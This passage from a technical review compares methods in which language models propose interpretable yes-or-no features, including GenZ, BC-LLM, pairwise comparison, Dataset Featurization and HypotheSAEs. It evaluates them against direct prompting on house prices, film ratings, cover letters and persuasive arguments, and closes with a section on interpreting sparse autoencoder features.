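| Plain prompting | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Full method, different embedding | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Full method, embedding without similarity information | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

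In all three tasks, leaving out refinement worsened the results more than leaving out the fitted vector did. The language model's first set of descriptions was evidently much worse than the best it could produce.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that an informative embedding is crucial. The clustering results support this, but in classification the useless embedding lowered the score by only 0.01. Class labels already show which texts belong together, whereas a clustering algorithm has to infer this from similarity. Ordinary *k*-means on the same embeddings scored 0.65 for clustering, so the full method produced readable descriptions with almost no loss in F1. An earlier method by Wang, Shang and Zhong, designed only for clustering, scored 0.62.

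These scores come from older models. GPT-3.5 proposed the descriptions, and Flan-T5, a small open model, checked them. The gap between the full method and plain prompting could be very different with current models.

The loop also left some redundant descriptions. When Zhong and colleagues clustered questions to ChatGPT, one cluster was described as help with writing or editing text and another as requests for feedback or evaluation. The language model illustrated both with the same message, a request to rewrite something as positive feedback for someone called Stelina. Zhong and colleagues suggest merging such descriptions or penalising overlap between clusters more heavily.

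### When a new description makes the model worse

GenZ alternates between fitting numbers and writing descriptions. The fitting steps are designed to raise the bound, but writing a description may not raise it, because the proposer doesn't calculate the bound and may return a phrase that fits the split badly.

Suppose a description agrees with 90% of the posteriors, which are all close to 0 or 1, and a replacement agrees with only 60%. The error rate adjusts from 0.1 to 0.4. The part of the bound that measures agreement with the checker then changes, per film, from

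$$0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1 \approx -0.33$$

to

$$0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.4 \ln 0.4 \approx -0.67$$

The bound falls by about 143 over the roughly 410 films in the training set if nothing else changes. Refitting the error rate makes the drop smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

GenZ can reject a poor description after adding it, since a poor description will often be the one whose removal worsens the model least. But each cycle adds five features and removes two, so if three of the five are poor, at least one stays in the model and influences the next split.

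An accept-or-reject step would test each description before it joins the model. The researcher fits the model with and without the description, compares the predictions on items that the proposer hasn't seen, and keeps the description only if the predictions improve. Many proposals may fail this test. In *When Do Corrective Features Help?* (2026), an agent proposed features to correct another model's forecasts, and selection kept an average of 12.4 out of 25.4. Features that the language model wrote as code had the lowest acceptance rate, about 9%.

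Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, build this step into a method called BC-LLM. It drops one description and splits the data at random, often in half. The language model proposes replacements using a summary of the first part, and the second part decides whether to accept one. In the simplest version, the probability of accepting a replacement is

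$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{p(\text{labels in second part} \mid \text{new set})}{p(\text{labels in second part} \mid \text{old set})}\right)$$

Both probabilities come from models trained on the labels in the first part. The search always accepts a replacement that makes the remaining labels more likely. If a replacement makes them a quarter as likely, the search accepts it 25% of the time. Accepting some worse descriptions lets the search leave a set that no single replacement would improve.

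The language model sees part of the data because it would otherwise propose many irrelevant descriptions. The rest is held back as independent evidence for rejecting poor proposals. Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with enough data, the procedure concentrates on the sets of descriptions that predict best, even if the language model's prior beliefs are poor.

BC-LLM also keeps every set of descriptions it passes through. In a study of hospital readmissions, a description about a history of drug use appeared in 76% of the sets and one about hypertension in 47%. These shares indicate how strongly the data support each description, information that a single final list would lack.

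In 37 tests on telling related bird species apart in photographs, BC-LLM averaged 68% accuracy. A boosting method that added descriptions based on badly predicted items but couldn't revise earlier ones reached 54%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of revision, because the boosting method also showed the language model only a few items at a time. A method that proposed its descriptions only once reached 64%, more than the boosting method, so repeating the search evidently doesn't help by itself.

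*Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) uses a stricter rule and accepts or rejects a whole set of ten features. The language model receives the classifier's errors, how often each feature is true in each class, and how much accuracy falls without that feature, then writes a new set. The loop keeps the new set only if accuracy improves in cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the classifier on four-fifths of the training texts and tests it on the remaining fifth. In a task about emotions, for example, the loop replaced "Presence of exclamation marks", which was true of texts expressing several emotions, with a feature about concrete threats that singled out anger.

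Average test accuracy rose from 34.7% to 41.0% on the emotions and from 65.3% to 69.0% on credit risk. On news topics, it fell from 82.7% to 81.3%, although the loop had replaced nine of the ten features and each accepted set had scored higher in cross-validation. Cross-validation accuracy on the emotions had risen by 10 to 12 points, compared with 6.3 points on the test. One would expect such a gap when the same texts are used to score one set after another, though the tests were small enough that chance could have contributed.

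Descriptions that apply to few items are hard to accept or reject on a small sample. A property shared by 2% of houses will occur in about two of 107 validation houses. Many of GenZ's house features name a single zip code, so a strict test would probably reject some useful ones. Cross-validation helps because every training house is used for testing at some point.

### When to stop

Removing a feature almost never improves the fit on the training items, since the model could have ignored the feature by giving it no weight. More features therefore nearly always look better, even when they only capture noise. GenZ's stopping rule has this weakness because it measures improvement on the training set.

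Jojic and Jojic plot the error on both the training and test sets. For the linear house model, the training error kept falling after the test error levelled off. For the neural network, the test error fell and then rose. The film model with a neural network overfitted sooner, and its test score levelled off early while its training score kept improving.

They used 80% of the items for training and 20% for testing, with no validation set. Picking the best cycle from the test curve makes its result look a little too good, as does picking the best of many candidates, so the choice needs a separate validation set. The 535 houses could provide 321 for training, 107 for validation and 107 for a single final test. During its search, *Long Text to Predictive Features* (2026) similarly fits a small model on part of the training data and scores each candidate on an independent validation set.

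A practical rule is to calculate the validation error after every cycle, stop when it hasn't improved for three cycles, and go back to the set of descriptions with the lowest error. The predictions should use the checker's answers rather than the posteriors, because the posteriors were already calculated using the target. If two sets have nearly the same error, the smaller one is easier to read and check.

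Most of the improvement may come early. Butler and colleagues ran 15 rounds and found that nearly all the gains came from the first five accepted sets, although one run on credit risk still improved in round nine. They recommend five to ten rounds. Feng and colleagues used five passes through the descriptions and suggest about ten for someone who also wants to know how certain each description is. A round in Butler and colleagues' method can replace most of the set, so these numbers don't translate directly into GenZ cycles.

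### Counting the checker's calls

The number of judgements is the number of items times the number of candidate descriptions. For GenZ's 512 films, 20 cycles of five additions require 100 descriptions and 51,200 judgements. Of these, 13,824 are for the final 27 descriptions, and the rest are for descriptions that the algorithm later removes or discards.

Testing several candidates for each addition multiplies the cost, but a first round on a small sample avoids most of the increase:

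| Procedure for each of the 100 additions | Judgements | Calls with up to 32 films each |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate, judged on all 512 films | 51,200 | 1,600 |
| Five candidates, each judged on all 512 | 256,000 | 8,000 |
| Five candidates judged on 50 films, then the best one on the other 462 | 71,200 | 2,500 |

Fifty films are too few to tell reliably which of two good descriptions is better, but they are enough to rule out one that has little to do with how the two groups differ.

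Removing features requires refitting the statistical model, but it needs no new calls if the program stores the checker's answers. With 25 features, two removals per cycle and 20 cycles, Algorithm 3 tries about 1,000 smaller models. This takes little time with a linear regression and much longer with a neural network.

Zhong and colleagues made about 100,000 calls to check around 100 descriptions against 1,024 chatbot questions. They used this small sample because checking was slow. Asking about several descriptions in one call takes fewer calls. BC-LLM asks about all the candidates for one replacement together, so five passes over four descriptions and 1,000 patients take about 20,000 calls, however many candidates there are. Butler and colleagues asked about all ten features in one call per text and needed about 5,000 calls for training. When descriptions share a call, the checker's answer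 about one may influence its answer about the next, so it's worth comparing a sample of the answers with those from separate calls.

Using a cheaper model as the checker also reduces the cost. In *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (2026), a frontier model such as GPT-5.4 writes each feature once, and a small model such as GPT-4.1-nano applies it to every row. The small model must still judge accurately enough, because in GenZ its extra mistakes would raise the error rate, and Algorithm 3 could then remove a good description.

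## Tests against asking the language model directly

A way to get features with much less computation is to tell a capable language model what the target is and ask which yes-or-no features would help predict it. In this *direct prompting*, the language model may see items and even their targets, but never a split found by a statistical model. If its list were good enough, most of the fitting and refitting would be unnecessary. Jojic and Jojic compared GenZ with direct prompting on house prices and film ratings, and GenZ predicted both much better. But the two setups in each comparison also differed in other ways, especially for house prices.

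### House prices

The dataset covers 535 houses listed for sale in 2016. Each listing has four photographs (the front, the kitchen, a bedroom and a bathroom), the floor area, the zip code, and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. GPT-5 turned the photographs into detailed text, so each item was a written record without the price. The target was the natural logarithm of the price, because many features change a price by a percentage. For example, a renovated interior adds more to the price of a large house than to that of a small one. The prediction function also received the floor area and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms as numbers, so the search didn't have to recover them from the text.

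Jojic and Jojic trained on 80% of the houses and tested on the other 107. With a small neural network as the prediction function, the median absolute error on the test houses fell to about 0.11.

For direct prompting, GPT-5 was given the records of all 535 houses, this time with prices, and asked for 50 yes-or-no questions that would help predict the price. It returned 52. The answers went into a linear regression with the same ordinary numbers, and Algorithm 3 removed features one at a time. The lowest test error during this process was 0.38.

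An error in log price translates into a factor, which is $e$ raised to the power of the error:

| Method | Median error in log price | Factor | Typical predictions for a \$500,000 house |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenZ | 0.11 | 1.12 | \$448,000 or \$558,000 |
| Direct prompting | 0.38 | 1.46 | \$342,000 or \$731,000 |

Jojic and Jojic call the second result a 38% error, which understates how far off direct prompting can be. Log errors are close to percentage errors only when they are small, and a log error of 0.38 means a prediction 46% too high or 32% too low. For comparison, they cite a median error of about 7% for the property website Zillow's estimates of homes that aren't for sale, but note that Zillow has far more data.

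The gap of 0.27 between the two medians is too large for chance to explain. If the errors follow a bell curve, the standard error of a median from 107 houses is about 0.01 for GenZ and 0.04 for direct prompting.

### Zip codes

Fourteen of GenZ's 23 house features name a location, and 11 of those are single zip codes. The other nine describe the building and its fittings, such as "Site-built construction (not a manufactured/mobile home)", a carport or wood paneling. None of GPT-5's 52 suggestions names a place. The closest are desert landscaping, waterfront access and scenic views, and many of the rest are features like fenced yards, green lawns and crown molding. The lists overlap a little, since both include plantation shutters, three-car garages and kitchen islands.

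Location therefore probably accounts for much of the gap, and finding that didn't require a language model. An ordinary regression can include a 0/1 column for each zip code, which a program can fill in without judgement. Because of GenZ's 2% minimum, each of its single zip codes covers at least about nine houses, enough for a rough estimate of the effect. Jojic and Jojic don't report such a regression, so we can't tell how much the descriptions of bathrooms and carports added to what the zip codes provided.

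The result reveals a weakness of direct prompting. GPT-5 didn't suggest location, even though its prompt included every zip code and price. The request for yes-or-no questions may partly explain this, because location has many values. Anyone who read the list would probably have noticed the omission, and a second request might have fixed it.

The prediction functions also differed. The 0.38 comes from a linear regression and the 0.11 from a neural network, which can learn, for example, that a three-car garage matters more in one area than in another. A fairer comparison would use GenZ's own linear model. Its test error levelled off higher than the neural network's, but Jojic and Jojic give no number for it in their text.

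Other choices favored direct prompting. Jojic and Jojic gave GPT-5 the prices of the test houses and kept whichever set of its features did best on the test. They also read GenZ's result from its test curve, so both numbers somewhat overstate performance.

### Film ratings

The film experiment is a better test of what the contrast adds, because GPT-5 couldn't have made much sense of the targets, which are lists of 32 numbers that summarise the films' ratings. Jojic and Jojic trained on 80% of the 512 films, the same share as before.

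They scored the predictions by *cosine similarity*, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction, whatever their lengths:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The numerator is the dot product and the denominator is the product of the lists' lengths. The lists $(1, -0.5)$ and $(2, 1)$ have a dot product of 1.5 and lengths of about 1.12 and 2.24, so their cosine similarity is 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. The similarity is 1 for lists that point the same way and 0 for lists at right angles.

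GenZ with a linear model reached about 0.59 on the test films. For direct prompting, GPT-5 suggested 50 features from the film titles and a description of the task. After the same kind of pruning, again with the best test result kept, these features reached 0.48. Replacing GenZ's linear model with a neural network lowered its result to about 0.52, which removed more than half of its lead over direct prompting.

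To show what these scores mean in practice, Jojic and Jojic simulated the arrival of a new film. They took a film from the dataset, set all its ratings to zero, then restored users' actual ratings in random order, recalculating the embedding as they went. Averaged over 100 random films, the similarity to the full embedding was about 0.38 after 1,000 users and 0.57 after 4,000. They conclude that GenZ's predictions are about as good as an embedding built from roughly 4,000 user ratings.

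The comparison with 4,000 users is loose, because they seem to include people who never rated the film. Jojic and Jojic write of "many skipping it, and some rating it". Netflix's 100 million or so ratings cover about 1.2% of all possible pairs of user and film, so a random 4,000 users would have given an average film about 47 ratings. The simulation also used films from the whole catalogue, whereas GenZ made predictions only for the most-watched ones.

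A model that predicts the same average embedding for every film would be another useful baseline. The 512 films are all popular, and the embeddings partly reflect who rated a film at all, so the films' lists probably have a lot in common. Such a model might therefore score well above 0, but Jojic and Jojic don't report its score.

### What the film features add

Jojic and Jojic observe that GPT-5's suggestions concentrate on genre, plot, theme and pacing, while GenZ's features lean towards awards, named people, franchises and release dates. This is a difference of degree. About half of GenZ's film features concern genre or content, such as horror, romance or films set in schools. GPT-5's list also includes being part of a franchise and "Won at least one Academy Award", while GenZ's features distinguish between Best Picture, the lead acting awards and Best Original Screenplay.

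GPT-5's list doesn't mention release dates or name any actors or composers. As with the zip codes, a regression could have used the release dates directly, because every item includes its year. But no column in the data records that John Williams wrote a film's music. Someone listing useful film features from general knowledge would have little reason to choose him over hundreds of other composers, whereas a split made from the ratings provides a reason.

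GenZ also had more attempts than GPT-5. It tried 50 to 100 descriptions and could replace weak ones, while GPT-5 wrote a single list from which features could be removed but not replaced. More attempts can help even without a fitted split. In the 2024 clustering tests by Zhong and colleagues, random suggestions with repeated refinement scored about twice as high as plain prompting. A fairer comparison would be to keep asking GPT-5 for new features, show it which ones the statistical model already had, and test as many candidates as GenZ did.

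### Comparing items in pairs

Items can be contrasted without a target. In the method of Arnaudo and colleagues, a language model compares random pairs of items. A single pair fits easily in a prompt, but any one comparison may miss a feature or mention an unimportant one, so a statistical choice model combines thousands of comparisons into a score for every item on every feature.

The model has two stages. The first is whether the comparison mentions a feature at all. If the two items' scores on feature $k$ differ by $\Delta$, the odds of a mention are

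$$e^{\gamma_k}\left(e^{\Delta} + e^{-\Delta}\right)$$

The part in brackets grows with the size of the difference, whichever item scores higher. The number $\gamma_k$ reflects how readily the language model mentions the feature. In a test on cover letters, it was −1.36 for experience with AI and −5.13 for the prestige of the applicant's employer. The estimated chance that the language model mentions AI experience is 34% for two equally experienced applicants and 66% if their scores differ by 2. For employer prestige, the same change raises the chance only from 1% to 4%. A missing mention is therefore some evidence that two applicants have similar AI experience, but very little evidence that their employers are similarly prestigious.

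The second stage models which item wins, given a mention. It uses the formula given earlier, in which $\beta$ represents a preference for whichever item comes first in the prompt. If $\beta$ were 0.5, the first of two equal items would win 62% of the time. The fit attributes these extra wins to position, so it doesn't raise the scores of items that came first more often.

In the cover-letter test, the position bias $\beta$ was 0.005, which is close to zero. Random ordering would have protected the scores from a larger bias anyway, because each letter came first in about half of its comparisons. When Arnaudo and colleagues refitted the model with a separate $\beta$ for each feature, the typical score changed by only 1% of the spread between letters. But the bias can be large with other language models and other texts. When four models judged student essays, the magnitude of $\beta$ reached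 2.6 for one of them, so the essay in the favored position would win 93% of comparisons between equal essays.

A filter then removes features whose scores are mostly noise. For example, "Narrative framing and tone" came up in 16% of the comparisons, but not consistently enough to rank the letters.

### Cover letters with planted differences

The 200 letters answer a real Google advertisement for a security software engineer. A program assembled them from templates and varied 18 attributes, such as years of experience, degree, school and employer, almost independently of each other. Sixteen were targets for the methods to find, and two were controls. A discovered feature counts as tracking a planted attribute if their correlation across the letters is above 0.4.

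GPT-5.4 mini made 4,000 comparisons, 40 for each letter. GPT-5.4 then merged the different wordings into 32 features, and 21 of these passed the filter. For direct prompting, GPT-5.4 read all 200 letters at once and wrote a scoring guide, which GPT-5.4 mini applied to each letter.

| Method | Cost | Features | Planted features tracked, of 16 | Features that mainly track one planted feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
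| Pairwise comparisons with the choice model | \$3.45 | 21 | 16 | 16 |
| Direct prompting | \$0.26 | 21 | 13 | 13 |
| Direct prompting, each letter scored 20 times | \$3.42 | 21 | 13 | 14 |
| Prompting on 27 samples of 40 letters, then merging | \$2.35 | 23 | 12 | 11 |
| Features from the pairs, scored by a language model | \$3.67 | 32 | 15 | 13 |

Scoring each letter 20 times raised the cost of direct prompting to nearly that of the pairwise method but found no further planted features. The scoring guide has no entry for the applicant's school, employer or number of programming languages, so more careful scoring can't recover those features. A model that reads all the letters at once has only one chance to mention a feature, while the pairwise method gives it a chance in every comparison. Employer prestige came up in only 7% of the 4,000 pairwise comparisons, but that is nearly 300 mentions,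 plenty to establish it as a feature.

The last row of the table shows that the pairs matter more than the choice model for finding features. When a language model scored the features directly from the pairs, they still tracked 15 of the 16 planted features, and all 16 with repeated scoring. The choice model mainly reduced the number of features that tracked nothing in particular.

The perfect score of 16 was also somewhat lucky. When Arnaudo and colleagues resampled the comparisons and repeated the merging, the method usually tracked 14 or 15. In a separate test on 50 resampled sets of letters, it beat direct prompting by an average of about two planted features, although the resampling left it with only about 1,600 comparisons. The lead seems real, but the letters suit the method well. Each planted attribute appears as a clear statement or a distinct sentence, and real applicants' strengths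 are rarely so independent.

### Arguments that change people's minds

The advantage nearly disappeared on real data. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their view. Earlier researchers had paired each successful reply with an unsuccessful one from the same discussion, as similar in topic as possible. The task is to pick the successful reply in each pair, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

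Arnaudo and colleagues ran 6,000 pairwise comparisons on 300 exchanges, each consisting of a post and one reply. This produced 29 features of replies, 16 of which passed the filter. They also tried two forms of direct prompting. In one, GPT-5.4 read a short description of the task and proposed 16 features without seeing any data. In the other, it read 752 pairs of replies, about 860,000 tokens, without being told which had succeeded, and proposed 42. GPT-5.4 mini rated each reply on each feature from 0 to 10, and a regression trained on 400 pairs predicted the winners in 800 others:

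| Input to the regression | Number of inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Features engineered by earlier researchers | 3,205 | 63.8% |
| Pairwise comparisons, all features | 29 | 62.6% |
| Pairwise comparisons, filtered | 16 | 62.1% |
| Text embeddings | 3,072 | 61.6% |
| Features proposed without data | 16 | 61.3% |
| Features proposed after reading 752 pairs | 42 | 59.9% |
| Length of the reply | 1 | 59.3% |

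The filtered features were correct on seven more of the 800 pairs than the features proposed without data. Each accuracy has a margin of error of more than three percentage points, so this difference could easily be due to chance. A language model's training text includes a great deal about persuasion, and what it learned from that text was nearly as useful here as thousands of comparisons.

Reading hundreds of replies didn't help GPT-5.4 either. Arnaudo and colleagues suggest that some of the 42 features capture differences unrelated to persuasion. With equal numbers of features from each list, the filtered pairwise features were 3.6 points more accurate on average, and here the margin of error excludes zero.

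The 16 features proposed without data overlapped heavily. Their scores varied in only about four independent ways, compared with six to eight for the same number of pairwise features. Someone who wants to understand the replies may value the pairwise features' greater variety even if it barely improves the predictions. The successful reply scored higher on "Concrete illustration" in 60% of pairs, and successful replies tended to score higher on all 19 features that had a clear association with success. These results may partly reflect length, because longer replies have more room for examples, structure and evidence, and length alone predicts the winner in 59% of pairs.

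### Features that help to reconstruct a text

A further alternative tests the suggestions instead of changing how the language model finds them. Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Featurization*, choose the features that best help a language model to reconstruct the texts. They need no labels or targets:

1. GPT-4o compares each text with five random others and writes five features that set it apart.
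2. A clustering algorithm groups similar features, and a program keeps one from each group.
3. GPT-4o checks the remaining features on every text, and the program drops any that are true of fewer than 5% of the texts.
4. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, receives the features that are true of a text and calculates how probable the actual text is. The program adds whichever feature helps most across the collection, then repeats this step until it has 50 features or none of the others helps.

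The measure in step 4 is *perplexity*. For a text $x$ of $L$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}, \text{features})\right)$$

If the model gives every token of a review a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. If adding "is about a kitchen appliance" raises each probability to 1/16, the perplexity falls to 16. Bravansky and colleagues average over texts rather than tokens, so that long texts don't count more than short ones.

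They tested the method on encyclopedia articles, news articles and Amazon reviews. Each test mixed 100 texts from each of five known categories, and a simple classifier then tried to recover the categories from up to 50 features. For direct prompting, GPT-4o read 100 random texts and wrote 50 features. Bravansky and colleagues tried one prompt that asked for features about topics and another that didn't mention topics:

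| Source of the features | Encyclopedia | News | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting, asking for topics | 99.5% | 73.1% | 73.6% |
| Direct prompting, general wording | 97.7% | 78.7% | 58.7% |
| Step 1 only | 94.8% | 73.6% | 56.1% |
| Steps 1 to 3 | 98.7% | 84.7% | 68.9% |
| All four steps | 99.4% | 86.5% | 76.8% |

The encyclopedia categories were so easy that every method did well. On the news, the full method beat the topic prompt by 13 points but the general prompt by only 8. On the reviews, the general prompt did 15 points worse than the topic prompt. A comparison with direct prompting can therefore depend heavily on how much work went into the prompt, and Jojic and Jojic report only one prompt for each dataset.

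The comparisons in step 1 weren't enough by themselves. Features chosen at random from them did slightly worse than the better direct prompt on the encyclopedia and much worse on the reviews. Most of the improvement came from removing duplicates and rare features and then selecting the most informative ones. In the cover-letter study, the comparisons did find features that direct prompting had missed. The two results are compatible because comparisons can find good features along with many poor ones that need to be filtered out.

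Bravansky and colleagues also used their features to predict which of two responses people prefer, but this test had no direct-prompting baseline. On responses written by chatbots, 50 automatic features reached 68.1% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for 14 features written by experts. On Reddit replies written by people, the 50 automatic features reached 67.9%, compared with 65.9% for the experts' features. With only 14 automatic features, accuracy fell to 65.5% on the chatbot responses and 65.8% on the Reddit replies, where it nearly matched the experts' features.

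Reconstruction favors features that affect many of a text's words, such as its topic or tone, but these aren't always the features that predict a target. When a film appears only as a title and a year, there is almost no text to reconstruct. Knowing that John Williams wrote the music would hardly make the words "Return of the Jedi" more probable, even though that feature is useful for predicting ratings.

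### When a fitted split is worth the cost

Direct prompting is probably enough when the target is familiar and the relevant properties are common knowledge, as with persuasive arguments. It's also the sensible choice when there are too few items to fit a split reliably. A fitted split is more promising when the pattern is specific to one dataset, or when a language model can't interpret the target, as with the 32 numbers for each film. The cover letters fall in between. Their differences were plain to see, but there were too many to catch in one reading, and random pairs worked without any target.

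Newer models will write better lists, but they may not close the gap in such cases. A model can't have learned the ratings in a private table. A stronger model also doesn't always get more from the same examples. When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 instead of GPT-4.1 to compare two groups of texts directly, the results didn't consistently improve.

Someone also has to check the suggestions from direct prompting, which weakens the argument that a split takes too much extra work. Applying 50 suggestions to 512 films takes 25,600 judgements, half of what GenZ needs for 20 cycles. The extra proposer calls, up to 100 instead of one, add little work by comparison. Most of the additional effort goes into programming and refitting the statistical model.

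A researcher doesn't have to choose in advance. Algorithm 4 can start from an existing set of features, so the two approaches fit together:

1. Fit a model with the ordinary columns, such as the zip code or the release year.
2. Add features from direct prompting, using at least two different prompts, and keep those that improve predictions on a validation set.
3. Fit an opaque model to embeddings of the items' text. If it predicts no better than the readable features, there may be little left to find in the text. On the debates, it was only 0.4 points ahead of the features proposed without data.
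4. If it does predict better, or if the items involve facts that aren't in their text, split the remaining errors and have the proposer describe the two groups.

Jojic and Jojic don't report a run that started from GPT-5's list. Such a run would directly measure how much the contrast improves results on held-out items over everything the language model had already suggested.

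## Explaining networks, datasets and model behaviour

GenZ splits items by a model's prediction errors, so its descriptions suggest what the model is missing. Other splits of the same items answer other questions. Take a collection of text messages and a neural network trained to filter spam:

| Positive group | Negative group | What a description can explain |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that people labelled as spam | The other messages | How the dataset's two classes differ |
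| Messages that the filter blocks | Messages that it lets through | What goes with the filter's decisions |
| Messages that activate one feature inside the filter | Messages that don't activate it | What triggers that feature |

"Contains a link" could be the right description in every row, but it needs separate evidence in each. Spam may contain more links even if the filter ignores them, and the filter may have a feature that responds to links but hardly affects its decisions. None of these splits shows what the filter does with a link once it has detected one. A researcher can find that out only by changing the message or the network and checking whether the decision changes.

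### Features that predict a target

HypotheSAEs, the three-step method in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, describes a network's features to explain a target such as clicks on a headline.

The first step turns each text into an embedding $e$ of 1,536 numbers and trains a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(e - b) + b_{\text{enc}})), \qquad \hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

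The list $z$ contains the activity of every feature, and $\hat{e}$ approximates the embedding $e$ using those features. TopK keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to bring $\hat{e}$ close to $e$. For speeches from the US Congress, $z$ has 4,096 entries, and at most 32 are active for any passage. Because each embedding has to be rebuilt from so few features, each feature tends to correspond to something recognisable.

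The second step runs a lasso regression from the features to the target and adjusts the penalty until exactly 20 features keep a nonzero weight. In the third step, GPT-4o receives ten texts from the top tenth of a feature's positive activations and ten from the bottom tenth, and describes the difference. It does this three times. GPT-4o mini then applies each description to 200 texts, and the method keeps the description with the highest F1 score.

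The negative texts in the third step activate the feature weakly, which makes the descriptions more precise but also changes what they explain. Suppose a feature is weakly active on a review that mentions a slow waiter and strongly active on one about a manager who shouted. Contrasting the two reviews suggests "mentions aggressive staff". Contrasting the second review with texts that don't activate the feature might suggest "mentions staff", which is closer to what activates the feature at all.

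The language model doesn't see the target, so a description could match its feature fairly well and still predict the target badly. The paper proves a limit on this loss. Let $Z$ mark the texts that activate a feature and $\hat{Z}$ the texts that fit its description. For a target between 0 and 1, let $S$ be the size of the gap in the average target between marked and unmarked texts. Then

$$|S(\hat{Z}) - S(Z)| \leq \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision}, \text{recall})}{\min(P(\hat{Z} = 0),\, P(Z = 0))}$$

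Precision is the share of texts fitting the description that also activate the feature, and recall is the share of texts activating the feature that also fit the description. If both are 0.9, and the feature and the description each apply to 10% of texts, the right-hand side is $0.1/0.9 \approx 0.11$. If the feature's gap is 0.30, the description's gap is then at least 0.19.

The guarantee weakens quickly as descriptions get less accurate. With precision and recall of 0.7, the right-hand side is 0.33, and the description's gap could be zero. Real gaps are often small; only one of the 15 significant descriptions of headlines had a gap above 0.16. The theorem is a good reason to prefer accurate descriptions, but each one still needs a test against the target on held-out texts.

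### How HypotheSAEs performed

The paper runs that test on three collections. The headlines come from Upworthy, a website that showed its visitors different headlines for the same article at random, and the task is to predict which of two got the higher click rate. The other tasks are to predict the star rating of a restaurant review and the party of a speaker in Congress. Each method produced 20 descriptions per collection. The table counts those with a significant weight in a regression that included all 20, after a Bonferroni correction:

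| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Cost on the speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | \$1.29 |
| The 2024 method of Zhong and colleagues | 5 | 11 | 8 | \$69.92 |
| BERTopic (clusters named by a language model) | 1 | 12 | 10 | \$0.19 |
| HypoGeniC (prompting with labelled examples) | 3 | 12 | 5 | \$11.02 |

HypotheSAEs found nearly twice as many significant descriptions as any other method. This count favours methods with varied descriptions, because two descriptions of the same thing share one effect and are less likely to both be significant. The methods differ less in how well their descriptions predict. On the speeches, a regression on all 20 descriptions reached an AUC of 0.70 for HypotheSAEs and 0.68 for HypoGeniC. AUC is the probability that the regression rates a random Republican passage as more Republican than a random Democratic one. On the reviews,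 HypoGeniC accounted for slightly more of the variation in ratings (78% against 76%), partly because some of its descriptions restate the rating.

The method needs few judgements because it selects features before describing them. Choosing descriptions for 20 features, with three candidates for each, takes 12,000 judgements regardless of the collection's size. Applying 20 descriptions to all 114,000 training passages from Congress would take about 2.3 million. To keep costs down, the paper limited HypoGeniC and the method of Zhong and colleagues to at most 20,000 training texts, so they had less data to learn from.

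The autoencoder seems to improve the descriptions. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* reports versions of the method without it, which describe entries of the embedding or the units of a small network trained to predict the target. The best of these versions produced 30 significant descriptions out of 60, compared with 45 for the full method. Average F1 between descriptions and features was 0.84 with the autoencoder and at most 0.64 without it. Three researchers also rated the significant descriptions of headlines and speeches. By majority vote, they judged 24 of 30 helpful and 29 easy to interpret.

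For the speeches, the paper compares its results with 300 phrases that earlier researchers had linked to one party or the other. A regression on those phrases had an AUC of 0.61, and adding 33 descriptions from a larger run raised it to 0.74. The descriptions are also easier to read. The phrase "oil companies" was on the Democrats' list, but it doesn't show whether Democrats were for or against the companies. The matching description is "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices".

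A significant description may not identify a cause. The phrase with the largest gap towards Republicans was "I ask unanimous consent", the kind of procedural language that Xu and colleagues tried to adjust for. This limit applies even to the headline data from Upworthy's randomised experiments. Upworthy randomised whole headlines, so a difference in clicks shows that one headline worked better than another. But the two may differ in length, tone and subject at once, and the experiment doesn't separate those effects.

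Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. They use this distinction to explain why some results, like these, are encouraging while a series of others are disappointing. HypotheSAEs fits the distinction, since it uses the autoencoder only to find candidates and tests the resulting descriptions on new texts.

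### What a feature does inside a network

Explaining the network itself requires knowing both what activates a feature and what effect the feature has. In a sparse autoencoder, a feature's encoder determines when it is active, and its decoder determines what it adds to the network's internal activity. Example texts show only when the feature is active. For instance, a feature that responds to opening brackets would have the same example texts whether it made a closing bracket more likely or helped the network find the start of the bracketed passage later on.

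Liu and Deng work from the network's weights, with no example texts. They multiply a feature's decoder direction $d$ by the matrix $W_U$ that the network uses to score possible next tokens:

$$\ell = \text{Norm}(d)\, W_U$$

Norm is the rescaling that the network applies before this step. The result $\ell$ has one number per token, and the feature makes tokens with large numbers more likely. For one feature of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, the tokens with the largest numbers include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

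Many features have no such theme. Liu and Deng counted a feature as *semantic* if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling and in meaning and its effect was concentrated on few tokens. Averaged over the layers, about 24% of the features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B met these criteria, but these shares depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng set by inspecting features. A more robust finding is that early features mostly detect words, while late ones mostly predict them. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features in the early layers promote a coherent set of tokens, while more than half do in the last layer. Matching the encoder to the input tokens gives the reverse pattern, with many coherent features early on and almost none after the first third of the network.

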